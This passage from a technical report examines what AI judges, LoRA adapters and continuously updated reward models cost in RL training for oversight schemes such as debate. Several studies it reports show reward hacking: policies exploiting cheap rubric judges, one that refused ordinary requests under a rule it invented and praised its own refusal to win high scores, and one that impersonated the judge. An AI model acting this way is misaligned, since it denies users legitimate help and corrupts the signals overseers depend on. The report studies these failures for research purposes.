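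The cause was partly that the trainer averaged the loss over the tokens of each output, so a short output counted as much as a long one and each of its tokens counted for more. On mathematics, the role that made the final decision wrote much less than the solvers and contributed far more than its share of the shared gradient. When Zeng and colleagues gave longer outputs more weight in one of the shared runs, that run learned almost as fast as separate training, peaked about as high, and then declined in the same way. In a debate with short critiques and long solutions, the same averaging would favour the critic, and a developer could correct it without a second model.

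The team most like a debate had a generator and an evaluator that could send answers back. With separate weights, it was the only kind of team that beat a model trained alone and then used in every role. But the evaluator had mostly learned to return answers that had hit the length limit, and at the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that retried every cut-off answer did about as well. So the result shows that two roles can adapt to each other, but not that separate weights produce better criticism. Each configuration was also trained only once, and unlike debaters, the models in these teams did not compete with each other.

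### Small adapters on one base model

The separate weights in those experiments were not full models. They were *adapters*, small sets of extra weights on top of a frozen base model. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $h$ columns unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $h$ columns. The *rank* $r$ is small, so the adapter has only $r(d+h)$ parameters, while the full matrix has $dh$. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows and a rank of 32, the adapter has 0.8% as many parameters as the full matrix.

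Training an adapter with 1% as many parameters as a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 11 GB of memory. Two debaters that share one base model need 140 GB for the base and 22 GB for the adapters, compared with 2,240 GB for training two full models. The reference copy needs no extra memory, because switching the adapters off restores the original model. Even with a separate frozen judge of the same size, the total is about 302 GB, or four GPUs.

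Measured savings are smaller, since adapters do not shrink the KV cache or most other working memory. In *SRPO* (2026), training with an adapter used about a third as much GPU memory as full training. Adapters save less compute than memory. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for developers, cites research from Thinking Machines Lab in which well-configured adapters matched full training using about 67% of the compute. Adapters do not reduce the work of generating text, because the machine still has to read the whole base model for every token.

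Evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that adapters lose little quality. The rank-128 adapter in SRPO reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full training on a mathematics competition with 30 problems, a gap of less than one problem. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that adapters matched or slightly beat full training with PPO on a seven-billion-parameter model. It suggests this may be because reinforcement learning doesn't need to store much in the weights. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per rollout, so the rewards from even the two million rollouts of a run like Qwen-CUA's could convey at most two million bits, while an adapter for a large model has hundreds of millions of parameters.

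*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this idea by distilling models trained with reinforcement learning into adapters with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model. Trained on only 100 problems, the adapters matched the original RL-trained models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. This shows that an adapter can hold what reinforcement learning teaches, but learning it without a teacher model might still be difficult.

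Adapters do less well in supervised training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a comparison that used 10 to 20 random seeds and chose its final models on separate data. On tasks with more than 1,000 training examples, adapters trailed full training by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. In another study it cites, adapters of rank 16 and 64 fell short in both continued pretraining and instruction tuning, and a rank of 256 closed the gap only in instruction tuning. This shortfall matters most for iterated amplification, because in its basic form the policy learns by imitating complete answers, which contain far more information than a single score. Debate and online reward modelling train the policy by reinforcement learning, where adapters do better.

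### Software for several learning models

Adapters also simplify the engineering. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) notes that the main training frameworks mostly support one policy on one pool of machines. It gives each model its own pool, which is simple but leaves a critic's machines idle until there are solutions to criticise. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) extends verl to run a separate loop for each of several different models, and by default divides the machines evenly among them. Feng and colleagues instead put all the models on one pool and move the inactive ones out of GPU memory. For full-size debaters, this means swapping weights whenever the turn changes.

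With adapters, the base model can stay in memory. *MinT* (2026) trains many adapters on one base model in turn, swapping only the adapter and its optimiser state. *MARLaaS* (2026), designed to serve many customers at once, lets different adapters generate in the same batch. In a debate, this could let a critic start on each solution as soon as it is finished, while the generator is still writing others on the same machines.

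## The price of a verdict from an AI judge

A frozen judge needs little memory compared with a policy in training, but it has to process every rollout. Scoring a batch can take almost no compute or several times as much as generating it, depending on the judge's size and how much it writes.

### Ways to score a rollout

Scorers differ mainly in how many tokens a model has to read and write for each score:

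- An *automatic check* uses no model at all. Comparing a final answer with a known one is practically free, though running a program's tests can take long enough to delay the update, as Gholipour and colleagues point out.
- A *reward model* reads the prompt and the rollout in one pass and writes nothing.
- A *one-token judge* is a language model that reads the same text and answers immediately. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to give a score from 0 to 9. They then averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, which gives a finer score for the same work.
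- A *reasoning judge* writes out its reasoning first. In the same experiments, judges with eight billion parameters wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens per verdict, depending on whether their training examples contained low-, medium- or high-effort reasoning.
- A *rubric judge* checks the rollout against a list of criteria written for that prompt.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn a rubric into a reward as follows. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for a desirable feature and negative for an undesirable one. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the rollout has the feature and to 0 if it does not, and the reward is

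$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. If the judge handles each criterion in a separate call, a rubric with 20 criteria takes 20 verdicts per rollout. One call for the whole list is much cheaper, because the judge then reads the rollout only once.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared the computation and time that different AI judges need. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem from a mathematics competition, which took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per problem and about 24 minutes on one GPU. A reward model with 1.5 billion parameters scored all 32 using 2% of that computation and 0.1% of that time. It was so fast because it writes nothing and read only the final write-ups, without the reasoning behind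 them. A reasoning judge as large as the solver used 55% more computation to check the solutions once than the solver used to write them. Checking each one twice took 57 minutes.

*PAIR* (2026) scores each step of an agent's work with two small trained probes, about 2,500 times as fast as a call to a language-model judge. In its cost analysis, the probes needed a few seconds of computation for work that would have taken a judge about 2.8 hours.

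### The cost of judging one step

A developer can reduce a judge's random errors by sampling several verdicts on the same rollout, or *votes*, and averaging them. The computation for one training step is then

$$C_{\text{judge}} = R \times V \times (T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{write}}) \times 2P_{\text{judge}}$$

where $R$ is now the number of rollouts, $V$ the votes per rollout, and $T_{\text{read}}$ and $T_{\text{write}}$ the tokens that the judge reads and writes for each vote. A model with $P$ parameters needs roughly $2P$ operations per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

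Generating rollouts of $L$ tokens costs $R \times L \times 2P_{\text{policy}}$ by the same reasoning, so the cost of judging relative to generation is

$$\frac{C_{\text{judge}}}{C_{\text{generate}}} = V \times \frac{T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{write}}}{L} \times \frac{P_{\text{judge}}}{P_{\text{policy}}}.$$

The number of rollouts cancels out, so a larger batch makes judging more expensive but does not change its share of the bill.

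Suppose a policy with 32 billion parameters writes 512 rollouts of 4,000 tokens each, which takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. The judge reads the 4,000 tokens of each rollout and writes 1,000 of its own for each vote, about as many as the high-effort judges above. The table shows the compute used for judging as a multiple of the compute used for generation. The last column assumes that the system keeps the judge's KV cache, so the judge reads each rollout once and writes eight verdicts on it.

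| Judge | One vote | Eight votes, reading each time | Eight votes, reading once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.31 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 70 billion parameters | 2.7 | 21.9 | 6.6 |

The small judge's total compute exceeds that of generating the rollout at the fourth vote if it rereads the rollout every time, and at the thirteenth if it reads it only once. The large judge uses more compute than generation from the first vote, because just reading the rollout takes 2.2 times as many operations as the policy needed to write it.

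Operation counts overstate how long reading takes, because models read much faster than they write. If only written tokens counted, the total for the large judge would exceed the total for generating the rollouts at the second vote, and the small judge's would at the seventeenth. Eight votes from a large reasoning judge take a great deal of compute by either measure, while a small judge can vote several times with less compute than the rollouts need. Extra votes from a reward model are useless, because it gives the same response the same score every time.

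Some judges compare two rollouts instead of scoring one. Comparing every pair in a group of $G$ takes $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons, or 28 for a group of 8 and 120 for a group of 16, and the judge has to read two rollouts for each comparison. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that, with groups of 8, training took about six times as long with a pairwise judge as with one that scored each rollout separately.

### Costs in real training runs

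*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of training a seven-billion-parameter policy for 312 steps with and without a judge. The judge increased the time per step by 22.6%, from 110.5 to 135.5 seconds. Each call to the judge took five to seven seconds, but the policy's own computation took up most of the step, and the scheduler overlapped much of the judging with it.

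In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a training run with a judge took 11.7 hours instead of 8.8, or 33% longer. It also used five GPUs instead of four, because the judge needed its own, so GPU-hours rose by 66%. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model that has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them per token.

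A reasoning judge can need as much hardware as the policy it judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 GPUs for policies of four to eight billion parameters and another 32 for their judges. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for judging. Training a judge beforehand took roughly another 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, which the formula above does not include. A developer can spread that compute over several runs if the judge remains useful for later policies.

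These judges wrote no more than about 1,000 tokens on average, but others may write far more. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) limited the judge's outputs to 12,000 tokens while training the judge, the same limit it set for the policy's outputs.

*SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, found that most of the training overhead was time spent waiting for verdicts. It shortens the wait by running the judge while rollouts are still in progress. Using smaller judges also reduces the computation. *DecomposeRL* (2026) cut a run from 240 GPU-hours to 48 by replacing a large judge with several tiny trained ones.

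### What more computation per verdict buys

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters. It first writes principles suited to the prompt, then criticises the responses by those principles and scores each from 1 to 10. Adding up the scores from several votes raised its average result on a set of reward-model benchmarks:

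| Votes | Plain voting | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Going from one vote to eight added 2.7 points, but going from eight to 32 added only 0.4. A second reward model can filter the critiques, dropping the half that look least reliable. Eight votes with this filter beat 32 without it, and the filter needs little compute because it doesn't generate text.

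On one of the benchmarks, 32 plain votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well as a single verdict from a version with 671 billion parameters. Using the small judge this way saves memory but not computation. Thirty-two passes through 27 billion parameters take as much computation per token as one pass through 864 billion. The larger model would need less even if it used all its parameters for every token, and as a mixture-of-experts model it uses only some of them. The comparison also favours the small judge because it had gone through reinforcement learning and the larger one had not.

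More votes may also be worse value than more solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared two ways of answering a mathematics problem with a fixed amount of computation. One is to write many solutions and take the most common answer. The other is to write fewer and pick the one that a reasoning judge scores highest. Measured in units of one solution, the second costs

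$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

for $S$ solutions with $V$ verdicts each, where $\lambda$ is the length of a verdict divided by the length of a solution. Their trained judge had a $\lambda$ of 2, so 32 verdicts on a solution cost 64 times as much as the solution.

With a model of eight billion parameters, the judge needed 8 times as much computation to match the majority vote, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. On harder competition problems, the judge nearly doubled the majority vote's accuracy, but used 256 times as much computation. As the computation budget $C$ increased, the ideal number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the ideal number of verdicts per solution as $C^{0.39}$. A developer with ten times the budget should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and collect about 2.5 times as many verdicts on each.

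Montgomery and colleagues used less compute by combining a majority vote with scores from a small reward model. With 32 solutions per problem, this combination was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the majority answer alone and 60.8% for the solution the reward model scored highest. A reasoning judge did better only when the total budget exceeded the compute needed to generate about 35 solutions. Picking the highest-scoring solution favours wrong solutions that the reward model overrates. This matters for training too, because reinforcement learning repeats that selection at every step.

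None of these three studies used the scores to train a policy. Majority voting, the cheap alternative to a judge, works only when answers can match exactly, so it cannot be used for many of the tasks that oversight schemes are meant for, such as research proposals and security reviews.

Checking an answer can also take much less compute than solving the problem. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave the same accuracy on mathematics problems when it checked a small model's work as when it solved the problems itself, and it used 193 tokens per prompt instead of 483. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), agents searched for facts that are hard to find but easy to confirm. Adding a checker raised accuracy from 35.7% to 45% with only about 100 extra tool calls.

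A judge can reach the right verdict and still give unsound written reasoning for it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones and found serious flaws in the critiques for 20 to 30% of correct verdicts. It then tested how well models could tell whether a critique was sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at $15 per million tokens, was right 73% of the time on its own, while GPT-5 mini, at $2, was right 86% of the time when it could compare the critique with a human one. The test had only 49 examples, but it suggests that giving a judge good information can improve its verdicts more cheaply than using a bigger judge. Debate also tries to improve verdicts by giving the judge information, though the judge cannot assume that the information is honest.

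### Judges in production training

In April 2025 Liu, Wang and colleagues wrote that judges like theirs were too inefficient for large-scale use in online training. By December, two companies had reported using reasoning judges to train models for release.

NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge made from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active for each token. The judge reads a conversation and two candidate replies, reasons about the replies' strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness, and ranks them. NVIDIA trained it with GRPO, sampling eight verdicts for each of 128 prompts per step. The company chose this kind of judge expecting it to generalise better than an ordinary reward model and so reduce reward hacking.

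*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report from the online retailer Shopee, describes training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters using a reasoning judge with only eight billion. Shopee trained the judge on a fixed set of preferences and froze it before the main run. Where a reference answer exists, the judge compares each rollout with it and gives a reward of 1 if the rollout is at least as good and 0 otherwise. This takes one comparison per rollout, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the group size rather than its square. However, if every rollout in a group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group.

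These choices differ in cost per token by a factor of nearly three under the formula above. The difference in cost per verdict is larger if NVIDIA's judge writes longer verdicts. Neither report gives the share of total cost that goes to judging.

### Cheap judges and exploitation

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy against a cheap judge and an expensive one, using rubrics for medical and scientific questions. Every 25 updates, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured exploitation as the share that three stronger judges all rejected.

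| Training judge | Agreement with the stronger judges | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76–83% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the cheap judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so the developer was paying for additional steps that made the policy worse. The other policy was still improving when training ended. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the cheap judge in the same way.

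A smaller judge can be better than a larger one. In the same tests, gpt-oss-20b agreed with the stronger judges about 90% of the time, nearly as often as the version with six times as many parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is larger than gpt-oss-20b, agreed only 62 to 68% of the time and wrongly accepted about a third of the criteria, which is the kind of error a policy can exploit.

Agreement on a fixed test is a poor predictor of how well a judge will work in training. Once trained, Liu, Yu and colleagues' one-token judges agreed with a stronger reference judge almost as often as their reasoning judges did. But every policy trained with a one-token judge ended up exploiting it. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters generally raised the policy's peak performance and delayed the exploitation, but did not prevent it.

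The extra computation used by high-effort reasoning judges produced policies that scored very well with the reference judge, but the best one did so by fooling it. It refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and then praised its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its outputs, and all of them followed this pattern. The trick also worked on stronger judges such as GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time.

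*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) even found an advantage for answer-only judges, which are cheaper than reasoning judges. In tests with four-billion-parameter judges, a separate reference rated the resulting policies. The policy trained with a trained answer-only judge peaked at 961 points, while the one trained with a trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. The best judge on a fixed test was not always the best one to train with, so a developer choosing between judges needs short training runs as well as a benchmark, and should include the cost of both.

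A developer who can only afford a weak judge can try to stop training before the policy gets worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop without a stronger judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to give the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being told. It tracked the stronger judges' scores with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the policy's true peak.

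No judge can make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even when gpt-oss-120b was the judge during training, strong judges preferred the trained policy to the original model only if they were given the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

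## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

A stronger judge delays exploitation, but it stays fixed while the policy changes. A developer can instead keep training the judge during the run on the policy's new outputs. This requires training a second model alongside the policy and a steady supply of new labels, often from people, who are slow compared with a training loop.

### Why a fixed reward model goes stale

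A reward model is less reliable on outputs unlike those it trained on. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that very good outputs are unlike the training outputs, because those come from the starting policy and tend to deserve low scores. The reward model therefore becomes less accurate as the policy improves.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues trained a judge that writes critiques. They used a second scorer, called MetaRM, to predict how closely each critique matched the main points of a human one. When they kept updating MetaRM during training, it stayed accurate, while a frozen version started out about as accurate but gradually got worse as the judge's critiques changed.

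A fixed scorer can also stop being useful by giving every output the same high score. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained policies with rubrics and counted the groups in which all eight responses got identical scores. In 95.5% of these, the shared score was at least 0.8 out of 1. All the responses now met the rubrics' criteria, so these groups gave the policy no training signal.

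### Offline, periodic and online updating

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared fitting the reward model once (offline), refitting it at intervals (periodic) and adjusting it after every batch of 64 choices (online). In the periodic version, the latest policy writes the response pairs for each new round, but the reward model and policy then restart from their original weights and train on all the labels so far. In the online version, both continue from their current weights.

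Developers have periodically updated reward models for years. Anthropic's report *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes mixing new comparisons with old ones and training new reward models and policies on the result. Comparisons between newer policies' outputs gave the reward models many more high-scoring examples to learn from. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this retraining happened about once a week. Repeated updating is still normal in production systems, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

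Retraining from scratch gets expensive because later rounds repeat the work of earlier ones. If a developer collects $D$ labels in $k$ equal rounds, round $i$ trains on $iD/k$ of them, and the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{iD}{k} = \frac{k+1}{2}\,D.$$

In the DeepMind experiments, each round was 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, so 200,000 labels took about eight rounds. Over eight equal rounds, the reward model and the policy each process 4.5 times as much data as in a single pass. Shorter rounds give better results but take more compute. Retraining after each of the 3,125 batches would mean processing 1,563 times as much data as in one pass.

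Online updating avoids this because the reward model trains on each choice once. It predicts that a rater will choose response $y$ over response $y'$ with probability

$$p(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}},$$

where $r$ is the score it gives. After each batch, the update changes the reward model's weights to make the choices that raters actually made more probable. The policy update then makes $y$ more or less likely according to the signal

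$$s = p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \delta.$$

If the reward model gives $y$ a 70% chance of winning, the signal is $0.2 + \delta$ for $y$ and $-0.2 + \delta$ for $y'$, where $\delta$ is a small positive constant. Without this constant, online training improved the policy for a while and then ruined it. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse, but gave worse policies than adding the constant. The update also penalises the policy for moving too far from a running average of its own weights, which replaces the frozen reference copy.

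### Fewer labels, more samples

The policy in these experiments started as a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback, simulated the raters. For each pair of responses, it calculated a preference probability and sampled a choice from it. The experiments used 200,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for the final evaluation, which measured how strongly the simulator preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's.

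The best version also used *information-directed exploration*, which selects the comparisons likely to be most informative. Asghari and colleagues gave the reward model 100 small output networks, which add less than 5% to its parameters and tend to disagree where the labels so far provide little information. Of the 16 responses to a prompt, the rater sees the pair on which these networks disagree most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, one such pair was "positive" and "Neutral". Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have given the reward model almost no new information.

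With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version matched offline training on 200,000. The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain, in which a million labels would match offline training on a billion. That figure is extrapolated from fitted curves, and the curve for offline training extends to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used.

The online method needs fewer labels partly because the policy generates more responses for each label. In the offline method, the policy generates two responses for the rater and later two more for its own training. In the online method, it generates 16 responses to each prompt that goes to the rater, then 16 to each prompt in a second batch that only the reward model scores. Information-directed exploration changes which two responses the rater sees but not how many the policy generates.

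| Method | Responses per label | Responses for 200,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 4 | 0.8 million |
| Periodic, eight rounds | 11 | 2.2 million |
| Online | 32 | 6.4 million |
| Online with information-directed exploration | 32 | 6.4 million |

To reach the same quality, however, information-directed exploration needed at most 20,000 labels and therefore 640,000 responses, compared with 800,000 for offline training. A developer would generate eight times as many responses only if it used as many labels as offline training did, and it would then get a much better policy. A GRPO run with groups of 16 already generates about as many responses per prompt as information-directed exploration does, so adding an online reward model to it would require little extra text.

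The offline method also needs labels beyond those used for training, to choose which version of the policy to keep. It saved the policy every 160 batches and kept the version that did best on 1,000 test prompts. With people as raters, comparing about 20 saved versions this way would take around 20,000 more judgements, as many as the best online method used for all its training.

The experiment's main weakness is that the same simulator supplied the labels and judged the results, so a policy that learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would have a higher measured win rate. Researchers often simulate raters this way. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also used a much larger reward model in place of people. The experiment's results show that online training learns a fixed set of preferences with far fewer labels, but not whether those preferences lead to good work.

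Real raters are also less orderly than the simulator. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that human labels are inconsistent in systematic, biased ways. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A method using a tenth as many labels gives each label more influence, so it probably needs more careful raters.

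### RACE: a scorer that rewrites its rubrics

The DeepMind paper gives no computing costs for its loop, but Chen and colleagues give full call counts for RACE, their system for updating rubrics. In RACE, a single model with 8 billion parameters is the policy and also writes the rubrics. A frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters uses each rubric to score responses. Training alternates between two phases.

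In the policy phase, each update uses 64 prompts. The model writes one rubric and a group of eight responses per prompt, and the judge scores each response once. If the responses in a group differ but their scores are nearly the same, the system attributes this to the rubric. It leaves the group out of the policy update and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Once too many groups have uniformly high scores, the rubric phase begins.

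In the rubric phase, the model writes eight candidate rubrics for each of 64 stored pairs, and the judge scores both responses under every candidate. A candidate earns a higher reward the more the earlier winner outscores the earlier loser under it. When the candidates stop improving, the system returns to training the policy.

With $N$ prompts or stored pairs per update and groups of $G$, the two kinds of update cost

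$$C_{\text{policy}} = NG\,c_{\text{response}} + N\,c_{\text{rubric}} + NG\,c_{\text{judge}} + C_{\text{train}}$$

$$C_{\text{rubric}} = NG\,c_{\text{rubric}} + 2NG\,c_{\text{judge}} + C_{\text{train}}$$

where each $c$ is the cost of one response, rubric or judge call, and $C_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of updating the weights. For the comparison with other methods, RACE made 500 policy updates and 200 rubric updates, which gives the following totals:

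| | Responses written | Rubrics written | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy update | 512 | 64 | 512 |
| One rubric update | 0 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Whole run | 256,000 | 134,400 | 460,800 |

Without rubric training, the same 500 policy updates would take 32,000 rubrics and 256,000 judge calls. Rubric training therefore adds 80% to the judge calls and roughly quadruples the number of rubrics the model writes. The judge calls take less computation than writing the rubrics, because the judge has a fifth as many parameters as the policy. If the judge reads each response in full and writes little, 1,024 calls take about as much computation as writing 212 responses.

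These counts stay manageable because all eight responses to a prompt share one rubric. In RLCER, a rival method, the model writes a separate rubric with each response, and the judge scores every response under every rubric. A group of $G$ responses therefore takes $G^2$ judge calls per prompt. For a group of eight, that is 64 calls, compared with 8 for a RACE policy update. For a group of 16, it would be 256 compared with 16.

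RACE also saves work by updating rubrics only when they stop separating good responses from worse ones. EvoLM, an earlier method, alternates between rubric and policy training every 50 updates, so it updates the rubrics as often as the policy. On eight benchmarks, policies trained with RACE averaged 73.0%, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM and 68.6% for RLCER. Policies trained with fixed rubrics averaged 70.1% when the rubrics came from the same base model and 71.0% when they came from GPT-4.1.

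RACE's advantage over EvoLM may depend on its settings. When Chen and colleagues aimed for shorter phases, or set aside fewer uninformative groups, RACE's average fell to 71.4%. The scorer needed updating more often as training went on. The average policy phase shortened from 27.0 steps in the first half of the run to 21.4 in the second, because rewards stopped varying sooner as the policy improved. A longer run might therefore need to spend a larger share of its compute on the scorer.

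The rubrics became more specific. For a problem about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, an early rubric mostly checked for the right answer, 144. A later one included the equation that leads to that answer, so the judge could give partial credit.

RACE adds no outside information about which responses are good. The judge uses the old rubric to choose the better response in each stored pair, and training rewards the new rubric for favoring that response more strongly. If the judge chose a persuasive wrong answer, rubric training would reinforce the mistake.

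### Other scorers that learn during training

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that updates an ordinary reward model without new labels. The reward model learns to predict the average score of the policy's responses to each prompt. It then treats responses that score well above that average as good examples and those well below it as bad ones. Accuracy on six benchmarks for reward models rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, compared with 76.4% after more training on old preference data. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave almost no improvement, because it forced the reward model to separate responses that were equally good.

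In a test of instruction following, the policy's win rate was 51.7% with a fixed reward model and 53.3% with SAVE. A new policy trained with the finished reward model reached 54.2%, but this requires a second training run. All the models had three or four billion parameters. Like RACE, SAVE cannot detect errors in its original preferences.

MetaRM gets outside information from human critiques, and Wang and colleagues measured how much time it adds to training. Updating and using MetaRM made each step 26% longer when they trained a judge with seven billion parameters (from 156 to 196 seconds) and 17% longer with 32 billion (from 655 to 766 seconds). These times include comparing the judge's new critiques with the human ones, which the system did while the judge was still generating others. Without that overlap, the increases were 85% and 33%.

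In *CAFE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a helper model has to keep up with the policy. Their policy is a search agent that can ask for advice partway through a task, so the helper acts as an adviser and doesn't supply a reward. With a frozen adviser, the agent's score peaked at 84.2 and then slipped to 83.6. When they updated the adviser after every 100 training steps, the score reached 86.6. From the third round onwards, each version of the agent did best with the adviser from the same round, so a later adviser was not always better. If the same holds for reward models, developers gain most by updating them on the current policy's mistakes, and may not need to do so after every batch.

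### What human labels cost, and how long they take

People are the most direct source of outside information, but they cost far more per label than a model. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts a human preference label at about $1.30 to $1.55, counting only the rater's pay, and a synthetic one at one to two cents, including the text to compare. Prices depend heavily on the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. For short TikTok comments, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports about 8 cents per human label and about a tenth of a cent per GPT-5.2 label, based on nearly 26,000 comments labelled for $28.

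At $1.30 to $1.55 per label, the 20,000 labels in the DeepMind result would cost $26,000 to $31,000, and the 200,000 for offline training would cost ten times as much. Labelling every rollout in a run the size of Qwen-CUA's would cost roughly $3 million, even at a price for ordinary conversations. Collecting one label for every 32 rollouts would cost less than $100,000. The price of human labels therefore need not rule them out of a large training run, provided that the reward model does most of the scoring.

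Delay is harder to deal with. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took about 57 seconds to make a simple judgement and about six minutes if they also explained their reasons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), comparing two long answers to a difficult question took 419 seconds.

Suppose 64 raters are always available and each judges one pair per batch. Collecting 20,000 labels takes 313 batches, or about 5 hours for simple judgements and 36 hours for long answers. If 512 GPUs sit idle during that time, about 2,500 GPU-hours are wasted for simple judgements and 18,600 for long answers. The larger figure is almost a third of what the whole Qwen-CUA run used. The real wait would be longer, since each batch isn't finished until its slowest rater is done.

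Few projects have that many raters available at once. The Skywork team had fewer than 20 and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. At that rate, 20,000 labels would take 7 to 10 weeks and 200,000 would take well over a year.

A developer can avoid some of the waiting by accepting labels that arrive late. A rater's preference between two responses still holds after the policy changes, so a late label is still valid, though it is less informative about the policy's current responses. This approach would be closer to periodic updating, but without retraining from scratch.

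Each label can also carry more information. In the study of long answers, raters who marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than for a plain comparison. The researchers used the marks to create an average of 10.4 training pairs from each judgement instead of one. MetaRM avoids the delay on questions that already have a human critique. A program compares each new critique with the human one, so the same human critique can help score any number of later attempts.

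These methods still assume that a person can judge the work in a reasonable time. In a post about their debate experiment, Kenton and colleagues call fast human judgement "hopelessly impractical" for tasks where one attempt can run to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to supply most rewards, while people design the rules, audit the results and improve the procedure.

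### Will updating keep working as models improve?

Online reward modelling adds fairly little computation. MetaRM increased the time per step by a quarter or less, and the DeepMind method generated no more text than offline training to reach the same quality. The larger requirements are memory and a dependable source of labels. In the earlier example, training a full-size reward model raises the memory needed for a GRPO run from 1,400 GB to 2,380 GB.

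Whether updating the reward model prevents reward hacking depends on where the model's mistakes come from. Fresh labels can correct mistakes about new kinds of output, as long as the rater notices the problem. For example, the policy trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to write solutions that impersonated the judge. A person would probably spot this at once, and a few labels might be enough to teach a reward model to penalise it.

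Updating the reward model cannot correct the raters' mistakes. If people or AI judges consistently prefer convincing wrong answers, the policy will only learn to exploit that preference sooner when updates are more frequent.

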